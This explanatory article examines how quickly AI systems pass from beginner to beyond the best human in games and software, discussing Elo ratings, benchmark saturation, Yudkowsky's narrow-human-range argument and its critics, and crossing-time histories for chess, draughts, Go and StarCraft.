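# How quickly AI systems pass through human-level performance on games and software

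## Human level, the human range and crossing time

The first complete chess program dates from about 1957 and probably played like a human beginner, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts. Programs now outplay every living person at chess, draughts and Go, and AI systems have also entered programming contests and ordinary software work. In each field, the question is how long AI takes to go from performing like an ordinary person to beating everyone. Some writers expect a short interval because they think people differ little from one another compared with the whole range of possible ability.

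The human range is the span of performance on one task from an untrained beginner to the best person alive. Crossing time is the number of years between the first AI system to reach a stated lower point of that range and the first to exceed its top. For chess, AI Impacts gives a range from a beginner's rating of about 800 to 2882, the highest any person has reached. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), also from AI Impacts, uses a range from 30 kyu, a beginner's rank, to at least 9 dan professional. The systems at the two ends of a crossing are usually different programs, often decades apart, so crossing time describes the progress of a field rather than the training time of one program, which is usually much shorter.

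Early game programs followed rules that people wrote. Many later ones used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to high scores. In self-play, the system practises against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. An AI agent is a system that works through a task by repeatedly choosing an action and observing the result, often with tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code.

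### Whose level counts as human level

Published work uses "human level" for people at almost every point of the range. Near the bottom are people new to a task. *ARC-AGI-3*, a benchmark for AI agents that the ARC Prize Foundation published in 2026, consists of small puzzle games without instructions, and an agent has to work out the goal by playing. The human standard is the number of actions that the median first-time player needs. *VISTA* (2026), which tests an AI system on several sets of games, notes that only players who completed the level are counted, which makes the standard somewhat tougher than the median of everyone who played. For a second set of games, *VISTA* uses a single novice, a graduate student in computer science, as its human reference. For a third, it uses the median score among 106 people recruited online, who had two minutes per game.

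Proposals for measuring general ability compare AI with people near the middle of the population. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing AI against a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school and reporting the share that the system outperforms. *A Definition of AGI* uses a well-educated adult instead. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose research experiments, sets a higher standard. It recruited 24 specialists, who each read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two specialists attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. This is demanding, but the best of two or three experts may be well short of the best in the world, and recruiting more experts could raise the baseline but not lower it.

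A percentile gives the share of a group that scores lower, so its meaning depends on the group. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades AI systems on a scale that runs from the level of an unskilled person, through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of adults who have the relevant skill, to above all humans. Counting only skilled adults matters a great deal when the skill is rare. If one adult in a hundred plays a certain game, an AI system that matches the median player is at the 50th percentile of players but the 99.5th percentile of all adults, because it is better than half the players and all the non-players.

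The upper end needs a rule too. For chess, AI Impacts dates the end of the crossing to 2006, when a program called Rybka had a higher rating than any person had ever reached. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match nine years earlier, in 1997, but AI Impacts does not use that date because winning one match does not show that the machine was the stronger player overall. Morris and colleagues likewise place Deep Blue one level below the top of their scale. An essay on *relative ability* sets a stricter test, reserving "superhuman" for systems that always win. It also advises against the term "human-level", which suggests a humanlike balance of skills that no AI system is likely to have.

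Games and contests suit the question because the best people in the world take part and their results are public. Elsewhere, the top of the human range is hard to find. Burnell and colleagues stop at the 99th percentile of their sample because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate and no practical sample is likely to contain the full range of human ability.

AI Impacts (2014) distinguishes AI that matches a person at any price from AI that does so at a human wage. Crossing time as defined here depends only on performance, so a system can pass through the human range years before it is cheap enough to use in place of a person.

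### Elo ratings and logarithmic scales

An Elo rating is a score computed from wins and losses, in which the gap between two players predicts their results. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, then for player A

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. If A is 200 points ahead, the exponent is −200/400 = −0.5, ten to that power is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 0.76. A can expect about 76 points from 100 games, for example from 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses. With a lead of 400 points, the exponent is −1 and the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

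After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between their actual and expected scores. Under the rules of the International Chess Federation, FIDE (2023), the change is ten times that difference for a player who has reached 2400. If such a player beats an opponent rated 200 points higher, against whom their expected score was 0.24, they gain 7.6 points.

The Elo scale is logarithmic, so equal steps represent equal multiplications. Every 400 points of lead multiplies the odds by ten, as *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* sets out, so a lead of 800 points means odds of a hundred to one. A logarithmic scale also suits the lengths of the tasks that software agents can finish, where going from one minute to two is as large a step as going from ten hours to twenty.

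Real games follow the formula only roughly. In 836 games between players exactly 400 points apart, the higher-rated player scored 88.2%, according to ChessBase's *The Elo rating system*, compared with the predicted 91%. FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025) reports that results had drifted away from the official table, and that the federation compressed all its ratings on 1 March 2024 to realign them. A 1500 rating from before that date may not represent the same strength as one from after it.

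Two other limits affect estimates of crossing times. FIDE publishes no rating below 1400, so beginners are missing from the official list, and treating the bottom of that list as the bottom of the human range would date the start of the crossing too late. Ratings also compare only players who are linked by games, directly or through common opponents. Rybka's 2006 rating came from a Swedish list of chess computers and Kasparov's from tournaments between people, so the exact year in which Rybka overtook Kasparov is less certain than it appears from their ratings.

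Testers have to measure programs above the human range by playing them against each other. As Manheim points out in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, a grandmaster who loses every game cannot easily tell a slightly superhuman program from a vastly superhuman one. Chatbots now have similar ratings, based on people's votes on pairs of answers. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model was rated 1,503 and OpenAI's 1,481, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Under the Elo formula, that 22-point gap gives the higher-rated model an expected score of about 53%. But these ratings compare models only with each other, so they don't show where a model falls in the human range.

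### Benchmarks and saturation

Most tasks have no tournaments, so researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A human baseline is the measured score of people on the same tasks. A benchmark is saturated when systems solve nearly all of it, so their scores no longer distinguish the strong systems from one another.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure the loss of separation between leading models. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the standard error of that gap (the size of difference that chance alone would typically produce) and call the result R. Their index is exp(−R²). It is 0.37 when the gap equals its standard error and 0.78 when the gap is half as large. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which they class as high saturation. The index can also be high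 when all the leading models are stuck at the same poor score, so these 29 are not necessarily benchmarks on which models do well.

Models may pass the human baseline on a benchmark while it still ranks them clearly, as Akhtar and colleagues note. A benchmark can also saturate before models reach the top of the human range, which is a bigger problem for studying crossing times. If a test is so easy that good professionals and the best person alive all score close to 100%, a system that saturates it could be anywhere in the upper part of the human range or beyond it. Stanford HAI finds that tests meant to last for years now saturate in months, so the records that could date a crossing often stop before the crossing is complete.

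### How the endpoints change the answer

In an invented game, the best person has a rating of 2850, and the strongest program of the day passed each level on these dates.

| Level passed | Rating | Date | Time until AI passes the best person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 800 | January 1980 | 34 years 10 months |
| Median player | 1500 | January 2000 | 14 years 10 months |
| Professional | 2200 | January 2010 | 4 years 10 months |
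| Tenth-best person | 2750 | March 2014 | 8 months |
| Best person | 2850 | November 2014 | – |

The crossing time in the same history can be almost 35 years or eight months, depending on where the count begins. Someone who first took an interest when programs began to challenge professionals would remember the crossing as very quick.

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs used to test how well computers and people recognise what a picture shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that computers took more than 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person and another 3 to reach that of a trained one. The project *AI Performance on Human Tasks* defined "beginner" as twice the usual human error rate and "superhuman" as half of it, and found that computers took two years to go from beginner to average and two more to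 go from average to superhuman. The three-year and four-year totals cover different ranges, because the first ends at the level of a trained person and the second at an error rate set by rule.

Such differences occur even within one series. In the AI Impacts (2020) results, the crossing for draughts ends at "superhuman" and the one for the video game StarCraft at "high professional", so the StarCraft figure leaves out the time from high professional to superhuman play. Sometimes the lower endpoint is missing. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that poker programs played almost exclusively against professionals and other programs, so nobody can say with confidence when they passed the ordinary player.

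### Duration, jumps and acceleration

People often confuse how long a crossing took with whether there was a jump on the way and whether progress sped up. These can vary independently, as the invented game shows. In the table, programs gained 35 points a year until 2000, 70 a year over the next decade and about 130 a year after that. Progress sped up, but there was no jump if a steady stream of slightly better programs filled the gaps between the dates.

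Two other histories could have produced the same crossing time of 34 years and 10 months. In one, programs gain 59 points every year, without any acceleration. In the other, they keep gaining 35 points a year, reach about 2020 by late 2014, and are then replaced by a single new program at 2850. That jump would be a discontinuity, an advance far above the earlier trend, worth about 24 years of progress at the old rate. A short crossing doesn't require a jump, either. In a field where AI always gains 1,000 points a year, it passes from beginner to beyond the best person in about two years.

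Whether progress sped up can also depend on the scale used to measure it. For the steady program that gained 59 rating points a year, the expected score against the best human player stays below 1% until 2001, reaches 9% at the start of 2008 and stands at 50% in November 2014. Someone who saw only its match results against the champion would see two decades of almost constant defeat and then a rapid rise, even though its rating rose by the same amount every year.

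## The argument that AI passes through human ability quickly

The best-known argument that AI will pass through the human range quickly comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* contrasts two scales of intelligence. The everyday scale runs from "village idiot" on the left to Einstein on the right. On the scale Yudkowsky prefers, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end, with the last two side by side, and the line continues far to the right, towards minds much more capable than any person's.

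The essay is about distances between minds and gives no dates or durations. Scott Alexander described what Yudkowsky's scale could mean for timing in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), on his blog Slate Star Codex. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, people using the everyday scale might expect it to match an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. On Yudkowsky's scale, it could match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

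The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same picture in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought it would almost certainly take longer to build a machine as clever as a village idiot than to improve that machine until it was much cleverer than any human. He also gave a simple formula for the speed of progress, in which "recalcitrance" means how strongly a system resists improvement:

rate of improvement = design effort / recalcitrance

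The argument has four steps:

1. Human brains are nearly identical in design.
2. The distance from the village idiot to Einstein is therefore small on the scale of possible minds.
3. AI moves along that scale without slowing down at the human part.
4. AI therefore spends little time there.

By Bostrom's formula, the time AI spends in the human range is the distance across that range multiplied by the recalcitrance (the difficulty of each unit of progress) and divided by the effort. If the distance is a tenth of what people imagine but each unit of progress is ten times as hard, the crossing takes just as long. So the argument holds only if the distance is short and the difficulty stays roughly level.

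### Similar brains, different performance

The claim that brains share one design rests on evolutionary biology. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter on AI and global risk, imagined an adaptation with ten necessary parts, where half the members of a species carry the gene for each part, independently of the others. Only one animal in 1,024 (two to the tenth power) would have all ten, so the separate genes would bring almost no benefit. Evolution can build such machinery only if each new part depends on parts that nearly every member of the species already has. Complicated organs are therefore common to a whole species, and individuals differ in smaller ways. One robin may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain regions and differ at most by what Yudkowsky's 2008 essay calls "engine tweaks".

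Katja Grace of AI Impacts accepts that human brains are very similar, but denies that this makes the human range quick to cross. *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. Their owner is building another car, which is still slower than any of them. Because the cars in the yard are so similar, he expects the new one to be fast soon after it reaches two miles an hour. But a slow car in the yard is a rocket car with a broken part, such as the fuel tank. It already contains nearly all the design work for a fast car, and an afternoon of repairs could make it fast. The new car contains none of that work, and the same gain in speed could take two centuries of engineering.

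A person of low ability may likewise have much the same design as Einstein but with more faults, whereas a weak AI system may be the best design anyone has managed. Grace suggests that harmful mutations cause many of the faults. New ones appear in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually, so some people always carry more of them than others. This would make people's abilities vary widely whether designing a better brain was easy or nearly impossible, so the variation is poor evidence of how hard it will be for AI developers to cross the human range. She allows an exception if the harm from a single mutation happens to be closely related to how hard it is to design a slightly cleverer human.

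Grace's most extreme example is a dead person's brain, which can closely resemble a living one. AI passed the level of a dead person years ago but did not quickly reach the level of a living one. A reader objected that a dead brain lacks the electrical activity that matters most. Grace agreed that this difference is important and said it was why similar structure is not enough.

The same reader suggested that computers might also be well designed but running badly, in which case developers could fix them quickly. Grace thought this unlikely because so many people are looking for improvements that they would already have made the easy repairs. Her argument implies that AI could take a long time to pass through the human range even if human brains are similar. Estimating how long would require knowing how wide that range is.

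### How far apart people are

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's diagram at a conference in 2006 and said that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Hofstadter and Yudkowsky may have had different scales in mind. In the comments on the 2008 essay, which first appeared on the blog Overcoming Bias, Anna Salamon distinguished the effort needed to design a mind from what that mind can accomplish. Chimpanzees are obviously much further from people than people are from one another in design effort, because evolution took far longer to produce that difference, but this is less obvious for accomplishments such as new technology. Yudkowsky accepted the distinction but doubted that the two scales would diverge much. He said he was trying to discuss whatever produces the accomplishments, and that only a human point of view would put Einstein so far ahead.

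*The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, collects evidence on how much people's accomplishments vary. In a 1957 study of scientific laboratories, William Shockley found that the top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were the most numerous. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Programmers are also said to differ tenfold, though this is disputed. All these people were good enough to enter their field, so the whole population probably varies more. Physical differences are smaller. The fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile.

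Other evidence points to a narrower range. The psychologist David Wechsler compared many human capacities in 1935 and found that the best person in a thousand was often only two or three times as good as the worst.

A large gap in output can come from small gaps in ability. If scientists' output is the product of eight skills, a scientist who is a third better than another at each skill will produce about ten times as much, since 4/3 to the eighth power is 9.99. Test scores can also mislead. A student who scores zero in the Putnam competition may still be far better at mathematics than most people, but the contest has no questions easy enough to show the difference. AI Impacts says it is unclear how much of the variation comes from general ability and how much from learning or separate skills. The evidence shows that people differ a great deal in what they achieve. But nobody has measured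 how much harder it is to build a machine at Einstein's level than one at the village idiot's, and that difference in difficulty determines crossing time.

### Whether progress slows at the human part

Yudkowsky (2013) argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that there is no known reason for the difficulty of building intelligence to rise sharply just after human level. The human brain seems far from the best possible design, since most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. He also noted that the evolutionary step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the earlier step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. It should have taken far longer than the earlier step if each gain in intelligence had been much harder than the one before.

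These reasons support steady progress, which would still be slow through a wide range. Yudkowsky expected great speed mainly because AI could improve itself. A system that became good at computer science could improve its own program, then use the improved program to find further improvements. If each improvement leads on average to more than one other of the same size, growth compounds, much as neutrons multiply in a nuclear reaction. He expected such a system either to get stuck without outside help or to improve very rapidly, with perhaps only a narrow zone of slow, steady progress in between.

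An AI that began improving itself could cross even a wide range of human ability quickly, so this part of the argument doesn't depend on the village idiot being close to Einstein in ability. Much of the historical evidence also counts less against it, because people made the improvements that took past systems through the human range. AI Impacts concedes that those cases are less informative about a future in which AI improves itself.

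The idea that AI moves along a single line can also be questioned. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues against ranking all intelligent beings from less to more intelligent, and predicts that even the most capable AI systems will sometimes fail at tasks that seem obvious to people. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree that intelligence is not a simple quantity, but in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they maintain that there are levels AI has not reached. But if a system can be above Einstein in one respect and below the village idiot in another, there is no single date when it enters the human range.

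### Alexander's attempts to reconcile the two pictures

Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument very convincing. Then he saw Grace's histories of AI in games, such as the roughly four decades in chess she describes in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015), and looked for a way both could be right.

He first considered Grace's own explanation, harmful mutations, and thought it left too much unexplained. Mutations can account for differences between people, but a mouse still seems vastly further from an average person than the average person is from Einstein.

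Alexander suggests that chess may be an unnatural use of the brain. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only the building game Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it performs a couple of operations per second on a machine capable of billions. Chess players may be doing something similar, with the best able to use much more of their brain's real power than the worst. The worst human play would then be close to the worst possible play, and AI would enter the human range almost as soon as it could play at all. Alexander offers driving as a counterexample. It relies on recognising objects and moving around them, which brains evolved to do, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to him to have been stuck for some time between the worst and the best human drivers.

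An AI system could also stay in the human range for a long time because its strengths and weaknesses average out. A self-driving car may have far better reflexes than any person but cope far worse with ice or animals on the road, so its overall safety is close to a human driver's. Alexander was sure that this happens, but was surprised that the average falls within the human range so often. A reader gave a good explanation in the comments, which is that people hold contests between humans and machines only where both have a chance. They don't hold them in compiling spreadsheets, because the machine would win, or in political charm, because it would have lost at the time.

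His last proposal replaces Yudkowsky's scale with an imaginary "zoological IQ", on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Humans have evolved so far beyond other animals that a person can be much worse than Einstein and still much better than a chimpanzee. If AI takes five years to go from zero to the chimpanzee's 20, it gains four points a year. At that rate, it needs another 7.5 years to reach the village idiot and then 37.5 more to reach Einstein.

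Alexander had little evidence for these numbers. As a very rough check, he compared brain sizes. Human brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres in a sample of 46 men, and chimpanzee brains range from 275 to 500. The gap between the smallest and largest human brains in the sample is 450 cubic centimetres, less than the 550 between the smallest of them and the largest chimpanzee brain. But brain size predicts intelligence only weakly, and Alexander expected most harmful mutations to make brains less efficient rather than smaller.

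Alexander's last proposal also has a worrying implication. If evolution took humans so far beyond chimpanzees in a short time, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists. He compares it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy for engineers to make bigger by adding hydrogen. AI could take a long time to cross the human range and still go far beyond it.

### General intelligence and training

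Defenders of the narrow-range argument can reply that chess is the wrong test. Yudkowsky was writing about general intelligence, the ability to handle a wide variety of problems that other species cannot understand. He compared differences in people's general ability to ["millimeter height differences among a species of giants"]. A chess champion differs from a beginner mainly because the champion has spent years on chess. AI Impacts allows that general intelligence might behave differently from the games it studied, partly because training may matter less for general intelligence.

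Yudkowsky gave two thought experiments in his Overcoming Bias comments. In the first, two clones of Einstein have the same education until age 23, when one goes into physics and the other is locked in an asylum. Their accomplishments end up very far apart although their brains started out the same. In the second, a virus kills so many people with high IQs that the whole IQ distribution shifts down. He argued that the next generation would still have physicists. Some of them would have managed a McDonald's in the old world, but in the new one, teachers would treat them as bright from an early age and universities would train them in physics.

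Another commenter, bob unwin9, guessed that people who are good at deliberate reasoning do more of it in half an hour than an average person does in a lifetime. He attributed much of this to learned reasoning skills that their culture had developed over a long time. The reply was that this supports Yudkowsky, because if people are biologically so similar, other factors must cause most of the huge differences in what they achieve. For example, most people could not write a thousand years ago, and schools have since changed that without any redesign of the brain.

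This defence makes the chess record less damaging to the argument, but it also makes the argument less useful for forecasting. Employers compare AI with trained people, so the human range for any job includes the effects of training. If the argument covers only untrained general ability, it doesn't imply that AI will pass quickly from the level of a poor programmer to that of the best one. To do that, AI would also have to acquire the equivalent of a programmer's training quickly.

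### The 2025 dispute over language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, came much closer to general ability and gave both sides a new case to argue about. In 2025, a social media user wrote that the chart with the tiny gap between village idiot and Einstein had been completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, but added that the time involved was less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years at most. Models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024.

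In the discussion that followed, some people argued that Yudkowsky had nothing to concede. They read the chart as a claim about how much room there is above Einstein, and no result from language models bears on that. One critic accepted the correction and admitted to reading him sloppily. Yudkowsky then told this critic that the first reading had been right, and that he had meant he was wrong about how long AI would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein.

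The critics' best evidence was Yudkowsky's earlier statements. In his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he predicted a sudden increase in AI capability and defined "fast" as weeks or hours rather than years or decades. One participant who had worked at his institute remembered expectations of days, weeks or months between AI that could do almost no intellectual work and AI that could overpower humanity. A passage of several years through human ability is far slower than either timescale.

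The most interesting defence was that language models pass through human ability slowly because of how they are trained. Developers first train them to imitate enormous amounts of human writing, which takes a model from nothing to roughly human performance within months. Imitation helps less after that, because the internet holds far more ordinary writing than work by the best people. On this account, an AI that learned in another way could still go from poor to brilliant very quickly. A critic replied that the predicted slowdown had not appeared. The length of the software tasks that AI could complete had kept growing steadily, if anything a little faster, after developers stopped relying mainly on ever larger imitation training.

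Others thought it was too early to judge. One pointed out that the best available models barely reasoned until December 2024, and eight months later two systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. If AI got from there to Einstein's level within a few years, the chart would look right. Although models knew more than any person, several people also doubted that they had reached the village idiot's level in every respect, because they could not yet work alone as reliably as many professionals who are poor at their jobs.

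Five years is a small part of AI's history, but it is hundreds of times longer than a week. The concession is therefore evidence against forecasts that AI will pass through human ability in days or weeks, at least for AI that people are improving. It is still consistent with a crossing that is short by historical standards.

### Predicted crossing times

The narrow-range argument predicts that AI takes much longer to get from chimpanzee to village idiot than from village idiot to Einstein. If GPT-2 (2019) counts as the chimpanzee and GPT-4o (2024) as the village idiot, the first interval was five years and the second should be much shorter. The choice of models is arbitrary. Using GPT-4 (2023) as the village idiot makes the first interval four years and the deadline for Einstein earlier. For single skills, the version of the argument based on training predicts that AI takes a long time to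 get from the level of untrained beginners to that of the champion, but much less time from the level of people who have practised as much as the champion. If AI passes through human ability quickly because it improves itself, the crossings should get shorter as AI does more of the research, however wide the human range is.

Grace's argument gives no reason for AI to speed up within the human range, so progress should look much the same below, within and above it. The time AI takes to cross that range should depend on how widely people differ at the task and how fast the field was already moving, so it could be decades in one field and a few years in another. Alexander's zoological scale gives a more definite forecast, in which AI takes several times as long to get from the village idiot to Einstein as it took to reach the village idiot.

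If long crossings come from averaging, the measured length of a crossing depends on whether researchers test a whole task or its parts. Suppose a job needs three abilities, and AI takes two years to cross the human range in each, starting in 2010, 2018 and 2026. A test of overall performance alone could place AI within the human range for as long as 18 years, while separate tests would show three two-year crossings.

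## How long AI took to cross the human range in board and video games

AI took about 49 years to get from beginner level at chess to beyond the best human player, and more than 30 years to do the same at draughts and at Go. It took about 21 years to get from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft. AI Impacts published these figures in 2020, based on rating lists, match results and histories of the early programs.

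| Game | First program | Beginner level | End of the crossing | Crossing time | Measure | Weakest link in the dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 1957 | About 1957 | 2006 | About 49 years | Elo rating | The 1957 rating has no known source |
| Draughts | 1951 | About 1956, 1961 at the latest | 1994 | Over 33 years, probably about 38 | Match results | The program took the title because the champion fell ill |
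| Go | 1968 | 1987 at the latest | 2017 | Over 30 years | Ranks, then match results | Early programs had no ratings |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 1998 | 2018, high professional level only | About 21 years | Match results | The start is the game's release date |

All four crossings took decades, but each has at least one endpoint that could move by several years.

### Chess

In 1951 Alan Turing published a program that could play a full game of chess, but it existed only on paper and he worked out its moves by hand, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*. The 49 years are counted from the Bernstein program of about 1957, which has a rating of about 800 on a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec gives no source for this rating, which is presumably a later estimate, since the international chess federation adopted Elo ratings only in the early 1970s. Another unsourced graph,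 by L. Stephen Coles, shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950. AI Impacts preferred Moravec's date because he seemed more reliable and because it gives the shorter crossing.

Later ratings are better documented. ChessBase puts the best chess program of 1970 at roughly 1400, and Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, reports that the best had reached about 2000 by 1980. Kenneth Regan reports in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that two programs, Cray Blitz and Belle, earned provisional ratings above 2200, or master level, in the early 1980s. HiTech passed 2400 in 1988. Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, then became the first to beat a grandmaster in a regular game and gained a rating of 2552. Moravec put Deep Blue at only 2700 to 2750. Rybka reached 2902 in 2006, above Kasparov's best of 2851.

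If Deep Blue had caught up with Kasparov by the time it beat him in 1997, the average gain was

(2851 − 800) / (1997 − 1957) = 2051 / 40 ≈ 51 points a year

If the period ends with Rybka's rating in 2006, the average falls to 43 points a year. At 51 points a year, each year's best program would score about 57% against the previous year's. Small yearly gains like this took chess programs from beginner to champion in 40 years.

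The ratings rose by about 69 points a year between 1980 and 1988 and 19 a year between 1988 and 2006. Much of this apparent slowdown near the top comes from combining different kinds of machine. Deep Thought and Deep Blue used special chess hardware, whereas Rybka's rating comes from the Swedish list, which tests programs on standard computers. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* shows that the best program on that list gained a fairly steady 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007.

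The year in which machines passed the best human is also uncertain. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by only 3½ to 2½ in their 1997 match. Regan rates players by the quality of their moves, as judged by a strong later program, rather than by their results. For that match he estimates 2850 for Deep Blue, give or take 190 points, and 2585 for Kasparov, give or take 260. These ranges overlap, so it isn't certain from the moves which was stronger. World-class players also drew matches against programs for several more years. Vladimir Kramnik drew with Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew two matches in 2003. Then the machine Hydra beat the grandmaster Michael Adams 5½ to ½ in 2005, and Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4 to 2 in 2006. Machines therefore passed the best human between 1997 and 2006, and the crossing took 40 to 49 years if Moravec's starting date is right.

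### Draughts

Christopher Strachey's draughts program first ran on 30 July 1951. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates beginner level to about 1956, when Arthur Samuel of IBM demonstrated his program on television. It bases this partly on reports that IBM's share price rose fifteen points after a demonstration, which is weak evidence of skill at draughts. Better support comes from a history by Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the team behind the champion program Chinook. He wrote that Samuel's program could by then easily defeat novices, as quoted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*.

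In 1962, Samuel's draughts program won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM called one of the country's foremost players. Nealey's tournament results never justified that description, and Nealey won a rematch the following year with one win and five draws. In 1966, the program lost all eight of its games against the two players contesting the world championship. But the 1962 win had convinced many people that computers had mastered draughts, and researchers largely ignored the game for more than 25 years. When Schaeffer asked why a Canadian funding agency had rejected his application, a member suggested that Samuel had solved the game thirty years earlier.

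Chinook's developers started work in 1989, and the program became draughts champion in 1994. AI therefore took a long time to cross the human range in draughts partly because researchers had neglected the game. With steady work from the 1960s onwards, the crossing might have been much shorter.

Chinook's 1994 title is also a debatable endpoint, because the program never won a match against Marion Tinsley, who was far better than any other human player. Tinsley, then world champion, won their 1992 match by four wins to two, with 33 draws. Their rematch stood at six draws when he withdrew because of illness, and he died in 1995. According to the University of Alberta, Chinook was clearly much stronger than any human by 1996. Using 1996 as the endpoint instead of 1994 lengthens the crossing from about 38 years to about 40.

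Draughts also has a limit that programs have reached. In 2007, Schaeffer's team proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and gave a strategy that never loses from the starting position. Programs can now improve only by winning more often against opponents who make mistakes.

### Go

AI Impacts' figure of over 30 years for Go is a minimum because programs had already passed beginner level by 1987, and AI Impacts did not look closely at when they first reached it. Early programs rarely entered human tournaments, so they had no ratings.

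The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* suggests a much earlier start. It describes the first program, written by Albert Zobrist in 1968, as just able to beat a beginner. Jon Diamond's program, written by 1973, also beat a beginner and played at about 20 to 25 kyu, near the bottom of the human scale. The crossing took 44 years if counted from Diamond's program and 49 if counted from Zobrist's, the same as for chess. Neither starting date is certain, because a win over one beginner is weak evidence and another program lost to a novice in 1971.

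Handicaps make it possible to track the progress of Go programs before they could match strong human players. The weaker side starts with extra stones on the board, and each stone makes up for a difference of roughly one amateur grade. In 1998, very strong players could still beat programs after giving them 25 to 30 stones. From 1987, the Ing Foundation in Taiwan offered more than a million US dollars for a program that could beat trainee professionals without a handicap. When its sponsorship ended after the 2001 tournament, programs had won only the smaller prizes for handicaps of 11 stones or more.

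For at least some years, progress in Go depended more on better methods than on faster computers. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* notes that extra processing power made little difference between about 2000 and 2006. Programmers then adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many partly random games from the resulting position. Faster computers could play out more of these games, so extra processing power helped again. In 2008, the program MoGo beat a professional with a nine-stone handicap. Zen did so with four stones in 2012 and three in 2013. The handicap fell by slightly more than a stone a year, close to the rate *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* found in several sets of Go records.

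The endpoint is much more certain. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in May 2017. Three games are too few to prove that it was stronger, so AI Impacts added another comparison. A new version that October won 89 of 100 games against the May version, a lead of about 363 Elo points. The October version would be stronger than Ke Jie unless the May version was at least 363 points weaker than him, which is hard to believe after its 3–0 win. AlphaGo had also won all 60 of its online games against top professionals that January, though with short time limits.

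### StarCraft

In StarCraft, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, with much of the map hidden from view. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, starts the crossing in 1998 because the game came out that year. The game's built-in computer opponent could see what the human player was doing at all times. Korzekwa got the impression, from private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs for tournaments, that someone could have written a program in 1998 that beat a new player without this advantage.

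This shows when a beginner-level program became possible, not when one was first written. If nobody wrote such a program until 2003, for example, the crossing took about 16 years rather than 21.

The start and end also come from different games. AlphaStar, another DeepMind system, played StarCraft II, which came out in 2010, so AI could not have taken much more than eight years to go from beginner to professional level on that game alone.

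The 21-year period ends on 19 December 2018, when AlphaStar beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz five games to none. He was a strong professional but seems to have finished only 13th in that year's championship circuit, so the period stops short of superhuman play.

The fairness of the match is also disputed. A person has to give every order by hand, while a program can command many units quickly and precisely. Korzekwa points out that AlphaStar compares less favourably with people if it is not allowed to give commands faster than they can. The versions that won in December could also take in everything visible on the map at once, whereas a person sees one part at a time. In January 2019, MaNa beat a version that had to move its view around the map as he did. AlphaStar reached professional level in 2018 if the task is to win by any means the software allows. But the 2018 match does not show that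 it made better decisions than a professional with the same view and speed, so by that standard the crossing may have taken longer.

### From strong professional to world champion

People tend to remember the end of these histories, when machines began to threaten the best players.

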